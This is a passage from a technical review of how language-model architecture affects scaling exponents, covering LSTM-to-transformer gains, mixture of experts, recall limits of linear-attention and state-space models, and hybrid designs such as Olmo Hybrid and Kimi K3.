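In one family of theories, the exponent depends mainly on the data. Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed a geometric version, in which the training examples lie close to a d-dimensional surface. A model with N parameters can divide this surface into about N patches, each with a width proportional to N^(−1/d). If the model fits a flat piece to each patch, its error is proportional to the width squared, and its squared error to the fourth power of the width. The loss therefore falls as N^(−4/d). A better architecture might fit each patch more accurately, which would change the coefficient but not the exponent.

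Yasaman Bahri and colleagues distinguish this regime from one in which a model has more data than its size can use. In that second regime, the gap between the loss and its limit shrinks as 1/D. Bansal and colleagues built this behaviour into their formula, and their last few data points follow it.

Eric Michaud and colleagues start instead from the idea that predicting text requires a very large number of separate skills. Merrill and colleagues restate the argument. Suppose that each token needs one skill, and that the k-th most common skill is needed for a share of tokens proportional to k^(−(α+1)). A model learns the most common skills first. After it has learned n of them, the remaining reducible loss is proportional to the share of tokens that need the others:

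Σ k^(−(α+1)), over all k greater than n, ≈ n^(−α) / α

If every skill takes the same number of parameters, the number of skills learned, n, is proportional to the parameter count N, and the loss falls as N^(−α). For data, suppose the model must see a skill T times to learn it. In D tokens, the n-th skill appears a number of times proportional to D·n^(−(α+1)). Setting this equal to T makes n proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), so the loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). Both exponents depend only on how common the skills are in the data.

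Merrill and colleagues added architecture to this model. They assume that an architecture can represent some skills compactly, while the rest, a share ε, take more parameters and examples. A more expressive architecture has a smaller ε. Under these assumptions, ε changes the coefficients A and B, and possibly the floor, but not the exponents, so a better architecture would give a roughly constant gain as scale increases.

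This result depends on the assumption that a skill's difficulty for an architecture is unrelated to how common the skill is. If rarer skills were harder for an architecture, its loss would fall more slowly with scale and the exponent could change.

The theory's match with experiment is mixed. For the transformer, a parameter exponent of 0.25 implies a data exponent of 0.20, close to the measured 0.21. For Gated DeltaNet, the theory gives 0.15 but the measured value is 0.23, although the intervals are wide enough to allow both. Merrill and colleagues also tested Gated DeltaNet with a restriction that should make it less expressive, and it scaled very similarly to the unrestricted version. They acknowledge that this may conflict with their explanation.

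*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the data exponent without fitting free parameters. The prediction uses two properties of a text collection: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer. The predictions match GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models on two datasets. Both designs are transformers, so this does not test whether other architectures would follow the same law.

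Loss may follow a power law without power laws in the data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes models trained on random walks through a network of points. Their loss followed a power law even when the data contained no power-law correlations.

In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that general features of today's models determine the exponents. In their theory, one part of the loss falls as the inverse cube root of training time, because of the softmax function that turns a model's outputs into probabilities. Other parts fall in inverse proportion to the model's width and depth. Together these give a compute exponent of 1/6, or about 0.17. They expect changes such as mixture of experts to change only the coefficients. Linear-attention models also use a softmax to produce their final output, so at least that part of the argument would apply to them.

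The predicted 0.17 is well above the 0.08 to 0.12 implied by the fits in Merrill et al. and Siems et al. Liu and Gore say their exponents hold only for large, well-trained models, so the smaller models in those two studies may not be a fair test.

These theories propose different causes, but they all predict that architecture mostly changes the coefficient. Liu and Gore mention other theories, based on simplified linear networks, in which the exponent depends on both the data and the architecture.

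Some studies outside language report exceptions. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) cites a study by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh of models that predict the forces between atoms. Some of the models had the symmetries of physics built in, so that rotating a molecule rotates the predicted forces. With the same data and task, the exponents for parameters, data and compute all depended on the architecture. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) reports that a redesigned recommendation model had a training-compute exponent 3.09 times that of the earlier design. These results suggest that architecture can change the exponent in some domains, though neither carries over directly to text.

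### How small a difference would matter?

If two architectures have the same floor but one has an exponent r per cent higher, its compute-equivalent gain over the other grows by a factor of 10^(m·r/100) as compute increases by m orders of magnitude.

| Difference in exponent | Over 3 orders of magnitude | Over 5 | Over 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.2 |
| 5% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 2.0 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
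| 20% | 4.0 | 10 | 40 |

A 1% difference in the scaling exponent would hardly matter, but a 5% difference would give a design that ties at 10^18 FLOPs a 2.5-fold gain at 10^26, the size of today's large training runs. For a transformer with an exponent of 0.093, a 5% difference is less than 0.005.

Current fits cannot measure exponents that precisely. Liu and Gore note that the data exponent for Chinchilla, a set of Google DeepMind models from 2022, was 0.28 in the original paper and 0.37 in a later reanalysis. That gap is larger than any difference between architectures in the data column above. The formula itself can also be wrong. *Skaling* (2026) fitted several formulas to low-compute training runs and used them to predict 112 high-compute runs. A formula in which size and data interact had about a quarter of the error of the standard additive formula. *Coupled Scaling* describes a comparison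 of optimisers in which separate fits were unstable and fits with shared exponents predicted larger runs better. Sharing exponents may be good practice for prediction, but it cannot show whether exponents differ, because it assumes they are the same.

Tuning can also bias the comparison. Siems and colleagues took their learning rates and batch sizes from earlier work on transformers, which could put KDA at a disadvantage that changes with scale. The experiments also cover a limited range of compute. The largest runs in the xLSTM study used about a thousandth of the compute of today's large training runs, and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo hybrid used about a four-hundredth.

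So the evidence makes a 20% difference between modern transformers and hybrids unlikely, and it probably makes a 10% difference unlikely too, but it cannot exclude a 5% difference. There is little evidence either way for designs unlike any of these.

Researchers could measure this better by tuning each architecture separately at every scale and comparing the losses directly, without first fitting an exponent to each. On the curve fitted by Gundlach and colleagues, a 5% difference in the exponent would change the loss by about 0.06 as compute grows from 10^15 to 10^18 FLOPs. That effect should be easy to see, because Siems and colleagues found that two identical training runs differed in loss by at most 0.002. An automated search could run the same test on its best candidates, but it would have to train each one at several sizes.

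## Has a new architecture ever changed the rate of improvement?

Two changes of architecture seem to have brought gains that grew with compute: the move from LSTMs to transformers after 2017, and the move from ordinary transformers to mixture-of-experts models. They are the best evidence against the view that a new architecture only shifts the scaling curve, but the size of both effects is uncertain. Newer recurrent models also suggest that much of the LSTM's disadvantage came from weaknesses that designers have since fixed.

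### Early comparisons

An LSTM reads text one token at a time and stores what it has read in a fixed-length list of numbers. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, compared LSTMs with transformers of the same size on passages of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted the next token as well as the transformers did near the start of a passage, but fell behind further on. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018) offers an explanation. It found that LSTM language models used only about the last 200 tokens on average, and that changing their hyperparameters did not alter this. By contrast, Kaplan and colleagues found that varying a transformer's ratio of width to depth 40-fold only slightly affected the loss.

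*Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021) found different scaling exponents for LSTMs and transformers trained to predict the next moments of sound in recordings of voice commands. Both had the same loss floor, but the compute exponent was 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the transformer. At those rates, the transformer's compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM grows about 1.5-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. The LSTM was better at small sizes, so a search that tested only small models would have chosen it. However, the study used one learning-rate schedule for both designs, which may have suited one better than the other.

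### Measuring the gap in language models

Gundlach and colleagues ran a similar comparison on text. They trained a modern transformer, a transformer resembling the 2017 original, and an LSTM at several sizes each. The transformers had about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the largest LSTM had 20.5 million. For each design, they tried eight learning rates at 11 widths in short runs and used the results to set the learning rate at every size. They then took the lowest loss each design reached at each level of compute, subtracted a floor of 1.9, and fitted a power law in compute, A·C^(−α), to the remainder.

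| Design | A | Exponent α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| 2017-style transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

To reach a reducible loss of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer. To reach 2.5, it needed 29 times as much. The growth follows from the exponents. If an LSTM needs compute C_L to match a transformer trained with compute C, then

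39.7·C_L^(−0.067) = 86.2·C^(−0.093)

and so C_L/C is proportional to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39. Each tenfold increase in compute makes the gain about 2.4 times larger.

Changes to the transformer after 2017 hardly moved the exponent, from 0.089 to 0.093, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from those changes as constant across scales. The difference is small compared with the LSTM's, but if it is real, it would double the modern design's advantage as compute grows by seven orders of magnitude.

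Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, their figure for a leading training run in 2023. They calculated each change's share of the total gain by dividing the logarithm of its gain by the logarithm of the total, because gains multiply.

| Change | Gain by 2023 | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
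| Scale-invariant changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The first two rows are the scale-dependent changes, and together they make up 88% of the log gain. Only the first is a change of architecture. The second is a change in how developers divide extra compute between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of it into larger models, but the Chinchilla study of 2022 found that developers should increase model size and training data at about the same rate.

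This gives the transformer a much larger role than the earlier paper *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) did. That paper treated the switch to transformers as a single multiplier of about 7, or only 20% of the log gain over nine years. Its estimate of the total gain, 22,000-fold by 2023, is also 6.5 times higher than the one in the table. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, many small innovations or errors in their own exponents could account for the difference.

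This growth explains why an unchanging transformer design seems to become more efficient every year when measured against an LSTM, but not against other transformers. When compute quadruples each year, the apparent gain is a factor of 4^0.39, or about 70% a year, without any new invention. A steady historical trend in efficiency could therefore come from a single discovery, the transformer in 2017, and a growing supply of chips.

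### Weaknesses of the LSTM comparison

By the usual estimate of six FLOPs per parameter per token, the largest LSTM used about 10^17 FLOPs, so the extrapolation to the 2023 figure covers roughly a factor of 100,000. Even the 29-fold gap seems to depend partly on extrapolation, because on the fitted curve an LSTM would need about 8 × 10^17 FLOPs to reach a reducible loss of 2.5.

The total is therefore very sensitive to small errors in the exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents 25% smaller or larger, holding the loss at 10^16 FLOPs at its measured value, they got totals of 485 and 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in both cases, so the ranking of the changes is more reliable than the total.

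A bigger concern is that the LSTM had only one layer. Gundlach and colleagues also tried two layers, which did worse at every size they tested. That justifies using one layer in tiny models, but not in large ones. Droppo and Elibol found that LSTMs worked best with about one layer for every 256 units of width, so a large LSTM would need many. Extending the one-layer curve to 10^22 FLOPs therefore compares the transformer with a one-layer LSTM that nobody would build at that scale.

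The parameter counts are also misleading. The largest LSTM was 384 units wide and had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the table that turns tokens into numbers took up about 19.3 million of its 20.5 million parameters, leaving about 1.2 million for the recurrent layer. In the largest transformer, more than half the parameters were in the layers. Making this LSTM bigger mostly meant making its table bigger, so we should not expect a model with large recurrent layers to follow the same curve.

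The LSTM's training settings may also have hurt its performance. Gundlach and colleagues followed an older LSTM recipe and sent the error signal back through only 32 tokens at a time, so the LSTM had little chance to learn to remember anything for longer. However, the test passages were only 128 tokens long, which favoured the LSTM by hiding the transformer's advantage on later tokens.

Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better hyperparameters might narrow the gap or change the exponents. They point out that researchers long thought a simple optimiser called SGD was much worse than Adam for training transformers, until others found settings that made it nearly as good. The field spent years finding the best way to scale transformers and has done little comparable work on LSTMs.

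### Modern recurrent models

*ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) trained updated LSTMs with up to 7 billion parameters. An ordinary LSTM needs the result for one token before it can start on the next, which leaves most of a modern chip idle. *ParaRNN* instead treats the memory at every position as an unknown in one large system of equations. It guesses all the values at once, then corrects them using Newton's method, which repeatedly replaces the equations with easier, linear ones. Chips can solve these in parallel, and three rounds were enough. This was up to 665 times faster than going token by token.

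They also trained GRUs, a simpler relative of the LSTM. The table gives perplexities.

| Parameters | Transformer | LSTM | GRU | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 17.00 | 18.40 | 18.56 | 16.49 |
| 1 billion | 12.90 | 13.11 | 13.20 | 12.26 |
| 7 billion | 9.55 | 9.16 | 9.19 | 8.62 |

The LSTM started behind the transformer and finished ahead, the opposite of what Gundlach and colleagues found. Their fitted curves imply that at about 6 × 10^21 FLOPs, the compute of the largest models here, an LSTM would need more than a thousand times as much compute to match a transformer.

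The LSTM's lead at 7 billion parameters is uncertain because Danieli and colleagues trained only one final model of each kind at each size and tuned each over only three learning rates. The LSTM also took 38% longer per training step, and at the rate the transformer was improving, that much extra training would have closed most of the gap. But limited tuning and the difference in speed could hardly have hidden a thousandfold disadvantage for the LSTM.

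Danieli and colleagues simplified the recurrence used in the LSTMs of 2012 so that each number in the memory updates separately. They then put it in a transformer's framework, with up to 32 layers, an MLP after each recurrent part, and short convolutions borrowed from Mamba. Much of the benefit attributed to the transformer may therefore come from the parts around attention.

Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M²RNN*, attribute the weaker performance of older recurrent models to their small memory. A GRU stores a list of numbers. Their design stores a table, as linear attention does, but updates it with a non-linear function. They trained models with 410 million parameters on 100 billion tokens. On WikiText, the GRU had a perplexity of 25.80, the transformer about 23.3, and the design with a table 22.92. Danieli and colleagues found a similar deficit for the GRU at 400 million parameters,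 so the small memory seems to hurt at that size.

xLSTM, the LSTM relative described in the previous section, also has a larger memory, and Beck and colleagues found it more compute-efficient than a transformer at every text length they tested. Recurrence, then, does not by itself condemn a model to a low exponent.

The transformer may have raised the exponent by removing a limitation of the old LSTM. Well-designed successors of both architectures now improve at similar rates, which fits theories in which the data determines the best possible exponent and a poor architecture can only lower it. If those theories are right, another jump like the one in 2017 would require today's models to have a comparable limitation that nobody has noticed, which has not been ruled out.

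Compute-equivalent gains also leave out one benefit of the transformer, introduced in 2017. Transformers could process all the tokens in a passage in parallel, so developers could train one model on far more chips. *Algorithmic progress in language models* raises this as a reason its estimate could be too low. An architecture can speed up progress by making more compute usable, even if it doesn't use each FLOP more efficiently.

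### Mixture of experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Gundlach and colleagues did not test this design themselves. They took the constant twofold gain they report for it over an ordinary (dense) transformer from earlier studies.

Newer work points to a larger gain that grows with compute. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They first found the best learning rate, batch size and balance of model size and data for each kind of model at each level of compute, which reduces the risk of a badly tuned baseline. They then varied the share of experts active for each token and the size of each expert, using between 3 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^20 FLOPs per run. The gain rose as the active share fell, and for any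 given design it rose with compute.

For a model with 3.1% of its experts active and experts of about the best size, their fitted formula works out at roughly

gain(C) = 7.2 × (C / 10^22)^0.10

That is 2.9 at 10^18 FLOPs, 4.6 at 10^20 and 7.2 at 10^22. It would reach 18 at 10^26 if the formula held that far. This growth is equivalent to an exponent about 10% higher than the dense transformer's. By comparison, the modern transformer's exponent is 39% higher than the LSTM's.

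Tian and colleagues tested the prediction by training a mixture of experts and a dense model on the same trillion tokens. The mixture of experts had 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active for each token, and the dense model had 6.1 billion. The mixture of experts reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute. This is good evidence that the gain is large beyond the scale of the original experiments, but weaker evidence that it grows steadily, since it adds only one point to the curve. The mixture of experts also needs almost three times as much memory, which a FLOP count doesn't include.

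Their curves omit a loss floor, but this probably does not explain the growth in the gain. If both designs share a floor, omitting it would make a constant gain appear to shrink, because the better model is closer to the floor and its curve is flatter.

*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) also gives a compute exponent that depends on the number of experts. It predicts that models with more experts should train on more data relative to their active size, as Tian and colleagues found. The size of the gain remains disputed. Forethought cites another study that estimates a gain of 20 at only 10^20 FLOPs, more than four times what the formula above gives, but both studies find that the gain rises with compute.

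If they are right, mixture of experts is a clearer case than the transformer, because the baseline is a modern, well-tuned design. The effect is modest, though. Increasing compute ten-thousandfold, from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOPs, would add a factor of about 2.5.

### What a small test can miss

In language modeling, a search that relied on small models would probably have undervalued the transformer but not rejected it. On the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, the transformer was already well ahead at 10^15 FLOPs, so a small-scale test would have found it but shown little sign of a gain in the hundreds. In speech, where the LSTM led at small sizes, such a test would have rejected the transformer.

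Larger tests avoid such mistakes, but they limit how many candidates a developer can test. Suppose a developer sets aside 10^24 FLOPs for testing, about 1% of a large training run today. Suppose also that one possible design has an exponent 10% higher than the current one and breaks even at 10^20 FLOPs. At 10^26 FLOPs, it would give a fourfold gain.

| Compute per test | Number of tests | Gain a test of this design would show |
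|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1,000,000 | 0.6 |
| 10^20 | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| 10^22 | 100 | 1.6 |

The most valuable designs could be the most expensive to find, because their advantage may show only in large tests. A developer can try a million designs with the smallest tests, but would discard such a design based on the results. The largest tests would reveal its advantage, but the developer can test only a hundred designs that way and may not include it.

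Selecting designs by their trend across several small sizes would help, because a design that is behind but catching up would survive. Adding tests at 10^16 and 10^17 FLOPs to one at 10^18 increases the compute by only 11%. However, the method depends on the trend continuing and on each candidate having suitable settings at every size.

The mixture-of-experts experiments show how the best design can change with scale. At 10^18 FLOPs, Tian and colleagues got the best results by using experts in every layer. At 3 × 10^20 FLOPs, keeping the first two or three of 60 layers dense worked slightly better. The best share of active experts that process every token also fell, from about 17% below 10^20 FLOPs to about 8% above it. Both choices had only small effects, but a search at 10^18 FLOPs would have got both wrong for a large model. Gundlach and colleagues left mixture of experts out of their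 own small experiments partly because it is hard to implement and measure at that size.

More compute makes it easier to discover architectures whose advantage grows with scale, because developers can run larger tests and need less skill to recognise the improvement. Forethought argues that even a badly implemented transformer would now obviously beat an LSTM, because the gain at today's scale is so large. But a search on a fixed stock of chips can enlarge its tests only by running fewer of them, or by first finding ways to make each test more efficient.

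## Do models with equal loss have equal abilities?

Two models can have nearly the same average loss but quite different abilities. Loss averages over every token in a text, so an ability that matters for only a few tokens barely affects it. Architectures differ most clearly in recall, the ability to retrieve something from earlier in the text. Some recurrent designs do better than transformers at state tracking, which means following a series of changes in order.

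### What the average hides

In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) trained a transformer and four linear-attention models, each with about 340 million parameters, on the same 15 billion tokens. They then looked separately at tokens that complete a rare pair from earlier in the same text, such as an unusual surname after a first name. A model can often predict such a token by finding the earlier mention. The table compares the transformer with KDA, the best linear-attention model overall.

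| Tokens | Share of text | KDA's loss minus the transformer's |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of a repeated rare pair, 1–511 tokens back | 1.4% | +0.07 |
| Second half of a repeated rare pair, 512 or more tokens back | 0.3% | +0.33 |
| All other tokens | 98.3% | −0.02 |

KDA's average loss over the whole text is about 0.02 lower than the transformer's, so by the usual measure it is the better model. But when the earlier mention is far back, KDA typically gives the right token about 28% less probability than the transformer. This adds only about 0.001 to KDA's average loss.

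Benchmarks can hide the difference too. Lindqvist and Orvieto changed the answers in a set of documents, so that a model could succeed only by reading the text. When they asked the original questions, the transformer gave the new answer 16.4% of the time and KDA 14.4%. When they instead prompted the models with the four words immediately before the answer in the document, the scores rose to 73.8% and 60.3%.

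### Why a fixed-size memory loses information

An attention layer's memory grows with the length of the text, but a linear-attention or state-space layer has a fixed amount of memory, so new information interferes with old. Merrill and colleagues report that in a model with 7 billion parameters, an ordinary attention layer needs more than 500 megabytes of memory after 32,000 tokens, while a Gated DeltaNet layer needs about 1 megabyte.

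Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove that no model with a fixed-size memory can copy arbitrarily long strings. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^L possible strings of length L. Suppose the memory can be in M different states. Once the model has read the string, everything it writes depends only on which state it is in, so it can produce at most M different copies. If every string is equally likely, then

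error rate ≥ 1 − M / V^L

A memory of b bits has 2^b states, so perfectly copying any string of L tokens from a vocabulary of size V requires b to be at least L·log₂V. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each token takes about 15.6 bits. A memory of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each can therefore hold about 2,050 random tokens. Copying a string twice as long requires twice the memory.

A transformer also needs more memory to copy a longer string, but its memory grows automatically with the input. Jelassi and colleagues show that two layers are enough for copying. The model takes the last n tokens it has written, finds the same n tokens in the original and writes the token that follows them. This can go wrong only if the same n tokens occur twice. In a random string of L tokens drawn from a vocabulary of V, the probability of that is below L²/V^n. For 300 random letters and n = 5, it is less than 1%.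 Their trained transformers did seem to match about five tokens at a time.

Jelassi and colleagues found that transformers learned to copy strings of up to 300 letters from about 1% as many examples as Mamba needed. They also tested published models on looking up a number in a phone book. When the phone book had 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion, even though Mamba models generally had slightly lower perplexity than transformers of the same size.

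### NVIDIA's comparison at 8 billion parameters

The counting argument sets an upper limit on what a model can store, and real models fall far short of it. In 2024, NVIDIA trained a Mamba-2 model with 8 billion parameters and 56 layers. Each layer's memory holds about a million numbers. At 16 bits per number, the layers together could in principle store some 50 million tokens, but the model began to make mistakes with phone books of only about 500 tokens.

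In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, Mamba, Mamba-2 and a hybrid on the same data with the same settings. The hybrid had 24 Mamba-2 layers, 28 MLP layers and only four attention layers. The table gives average accuracy on five standard tests of common sense and science, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, with five worked examples in the prompt.

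| Model | Training tokens | Five standard tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.1 trillion | 67.9% | 46.3% |
| Mamba | 1.1 trillion | 68.1% | 28.0% |
| Mamba-2 | 1.1 trillion | 68.6% | 29.2% |
| Transformer | 3.5 trillion | 68.1% | 50.1% |
| Mamba-2 | 3.5 trillion | 70.6% | 48.7% |
| Hybrid | 3.5 trillion | 70.7% | 53.6% |

After 1.1 trillion tokens, the two state-space models matched the transformer on the standard tests but scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU. When Waleffe and colleagues removed the lettered options and compared the probabilities of the full answers, all three models scored between 38% and 39%. The state-space models had the knowledge but apparently had trouble connecting an answer to its letter.

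Longer training nearly closed that gap, though the longer runs also used a larger batch size and a higher learning rate. Even with the longer training, Mamba-2 still failed on phone-book lists that the transformer handled almost perfectly, up to the transformer's limit of 4,096 tokens. Mamba-2's wrong numbers often had many of the right digits in the right places, so its memory had kept an approximate version of the list.

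Four attention layers were enough to fix this. The hybrid beat the transformer on all 12 short tasks tested, by an average of 2.65 points. A version trained for longer texts looked up numbers perfectly in phone books of more than 150,000 tokens, but it was weaker than the transformer on three tasks that required combining information from several documents. Waleffe and colleagues predicted that the hybrid would generate text up to eight times faster than the transformer with long contexts and at about the same speed with short ones.

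### How much a fixed memory can recall

More recently, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) measured how recall depends on memory size in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*. In their task, a model reads F pairs of random tokens and must give the second token of a pair when it sees the first. They found that a simplified Mamba stores the pairs much like a hash table, a standard way to pack many entries into a small space. The model turns each token into a short list of numbers and adds all the pairs into one table of N × D numbers.

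When the model looks up a pair, the right answer gets a score of about 1, while the other pairs add random noise with a standard deviation of about √(F/ND). The right answer must beat the luckiest of roughly V wrong ones, which typically scores √(2 ln V) standard deviations above zero. For a large number of pairs, the chance of success is therefore

P(correct) ≈ Φ(√(ND/F) − √(2 ln V))

where Φ(x) is again the share of the normal bell curve below x. With a vocabulary of 50,000, 98% accuracy takes about 44 numbers of memory per pair. With a vocabulary of 1,024, it takes about 33. The memory must therefore grow in proportion to the number of facts, but only slowly with the vocabulary. Koren and colleagues also prove that any model with a fixed-size memory needs at least this kind of growth. Their exact formula applies to a simplified Mamba with one layer, though full Mamba models followed the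 same curve after an adjustment to one constant.

Lindqvist and Orvieto found a similar pattern for linear attention, which recalled roughly one pair for every 32 to 36 numbers of memory. Changing the number of parameters made little difference if the memory stayed the same size. From this they predicted that one layer of their language models could recall about 3,600 pairs. When they trained single layers on the task, a DeltaNet layer recalled 3,442 of 4,096 pairs.

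Ordinary training does not teach a model to use this capacity. When Lindqvist and Orvieto gave their language models a passage of 2,048 tokens followed by a copy of it, the transformer predicted 95% of the copied tokens and DeltaNet only 56%. DeltaNet could predict about half of such tokens without the original passage. After extra training on copying, DeltaNet reached 99.8% on passages twice as long, but it became much worse at ordinary prediction.

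A milder change avoided most of that damage. The change, made in the last fifth of training, was to repeat some sentences and give more weight to tokens that depend on distant text. The linear-attention models' accuracy at extracting facts from documents rose by 18.5 percentage points on average, while their perplexity on ordinary text got worse by 2.0, so recall improved even though loss rose. Transformers also benefited, so the change did not make the architectures equal. But the result shows that part of an apparent difference between architectures can come from a training recipe that suits one of them better.

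### State tracking

If five cups each hide a different object and go through a long list of swaps, working out where an object ends up requires applying the swaps in order. Tracking variables in a program that repeatedly exchanges their values is the same problem.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the tokens at once, so the model can perform only a limited number of sequential steps. Merrill and colleagues explain that no transformer of fixed depth can solve this problem for lists of every length if a widely believed but unproved conjecture in complexity theory is true. Mamba has the same limitation, despite being recurrent, because its update rule is too simple.

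Gated DeltaNet can overcome the limitation with a small change. Leaving aside its gradual forgetting, each new token multiplies the memory table by I − βkkᵀ, where I leaves the table unchanged and k is the token's key, scaled to length 1. Normally β lies between 0 and 1, so this step can only weaken what the table stores under k. If β can go up to 2, the step can also reverse it. With k = (1, −1)/√2 and β = 2,

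I − 2kkᵀ = [0 1; 1 0]

which swaps two entries. One token can therefore carry out one swap, and the model can follow a list of any length.

Merrill and colleagues tested this by training small models on snippets of code. The transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the number of swaps grew, while the modified Gated DeltaNet and a hybrid stayed nearly perfect. The unmodified Gated DeltaNet scored 22% after 128 swaps, about the same as guessing. The modified model scored 68% at looking up one entry in a list of 128, while the transformer was nearly perfect. Only the hybrid could reliably combine the two skills by tracking which variable held a position and then looking up the entry there.

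Here the architecture does add an ability, but the practical value is uncertain. The limit applies to answers a transformer gives immediately. A transformer can get around it by writing out intermediate steps, though this requires generating more tokens. Three hybrids that companies have released, Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear, leave out the modification. Olmo Hybrid, the 7-billion-parameter model that Merrill and colleagues built with it, showed no clear advantage in programming. After the main stage of training, Olmo Hybrid scored 17.1% on programming tests, against 19.6% for the comparable transformer, Olmo 3. After a second stage, it was slightly ahead, at 32.9% to 32.1%.

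### Hybrids in use

Since 2024, developers have mostly combined the two kinds of memory. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) lists several examples. Jamba and Nemotron-H mix Mamba with attention, MiniMax-01 uses another form of linear attention, and Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 use Gated DeltaNet. The attention layers do most of the long-range recall in such models, but *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that the other layers build the query that the attention layers use to search the text. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a hybrid on step-by-step reasoning can damage its long-range recall.

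Another way to reduce the computation needed for long texts is sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones. Olmo 3 uses a simple form of it. In three-quarters of its attention layers, tokens attend only to the last 4,096 tokens, and in the rest they attend to all earlier tokens. Olmo Hybrid replaces the restricted layers with Gated DeltaNet, so the two models allow a direct comparison of these approaches.

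On RULER, a set of tests of retrieval and tracking in long texts, Olmo Hybrid scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. More than half of that lead came from a different method of adapting the model to long texts, since the hybrid scored 76.9 with Olmo 3's method. At 4,000 tokens, Olmo 3 led 95.8 to 92.8. Falcon Mamba, a pure state-space model of similar size and training length, scored 68.2 at 4,000 tokens and only 4.7 at 32,000, so a few attention layers still seem necessary.

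The hybrid could also reduce the compute needed for reinforcement learning, because this training requires a model to generate many long answers. Merrill and colleagues projected the GPU time needed to generate 1.7 million of them.

| Context length | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid | Olmo Hybrid, slower but more reliable setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 9,100 GPU-hours | 2,200 | 3,700 |
| 32,000 tokens | 73,800 GPU-hours | 44,200 | 58,900 |

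Olmo 3 is easy to beat here because it lacks a common technique for shrinking the stored keys and values. The faster setting also lowered the hybrid's test scores unless the developers stored its memory at higher precision. Even so, a developer with a fixed number of chips could train on more or longer answers.

Olmo Hybrid had a lower loss than Olmo 3 but did worse on competition mathematics after post-training. Merrill and colleagues gave both models similar post-training, using data designed largely for Olmo 3. The hybrid then scored 4.5 points higher on MMLU, but 10.1% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, against 23.5% for Olmo 3. Data better suited to the hybrid might close the AIME gap.

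Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi, reports more uniform gains. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that a hybrid of KDA and attention outperformed full attention on short texts, on long texts and in reinforcement learning. The company then used KDA in Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. *Kimi K3* (Moonshot AI) reports that the model can take in a million tokens at once.

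Each KDA head in Kimi K3 stores a single table of 128 × 128 numbers, as codepointer explains in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. An ordinary attention head with keys and values of 128 numbers each would store more than that after 64 tokens. After a million tokens, it would need more than 15,000 times as much memory as the KDA head.

Moonshot AI says Kimi K3 trains about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor. But *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* attributes the gain to several changes together, including a sparser mixture of experts and better data, so linear attention's contribution is unknown.

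A new architecture can therefore be valuable even if its loss falls with scale at the same rate as a transformer's. A compute-equivalent gain based on training loss omits greater efficiency on long contexts and long reasoning, which could matter a great deal as models use more of their compute to generate text. It also omits lost abilities. In Lindqvist and Orvieto's experiment, a search that ranked designs by loss alone would have ranked KDA above the transformer, despite KDA's weaker recall.

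## Does architecture matter more than data and the rest of training?

Since 2019, better data has improved small language models more than better architectures have. Over a longer period, architecture looks more important, mainly because of the switch to transformers after 2017. At the leading companies, much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning. These companies publish too little to show how much their latest architectures contributed.

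### What "algorithmic progress" includes

*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates how quickly better software has cut the compute needed to train a language model. The researchers used results for about 230 models from 2012 to 2023, measured on WikiText and Penn Treebank. To the usual scaling law in model size N and data D, they added factors that shrink with the calendar year Y:

L = A·N^(−α)·e^(−a(Y−Y₀)) + B·D^(−β)·e^(−b(Y−Y₀))

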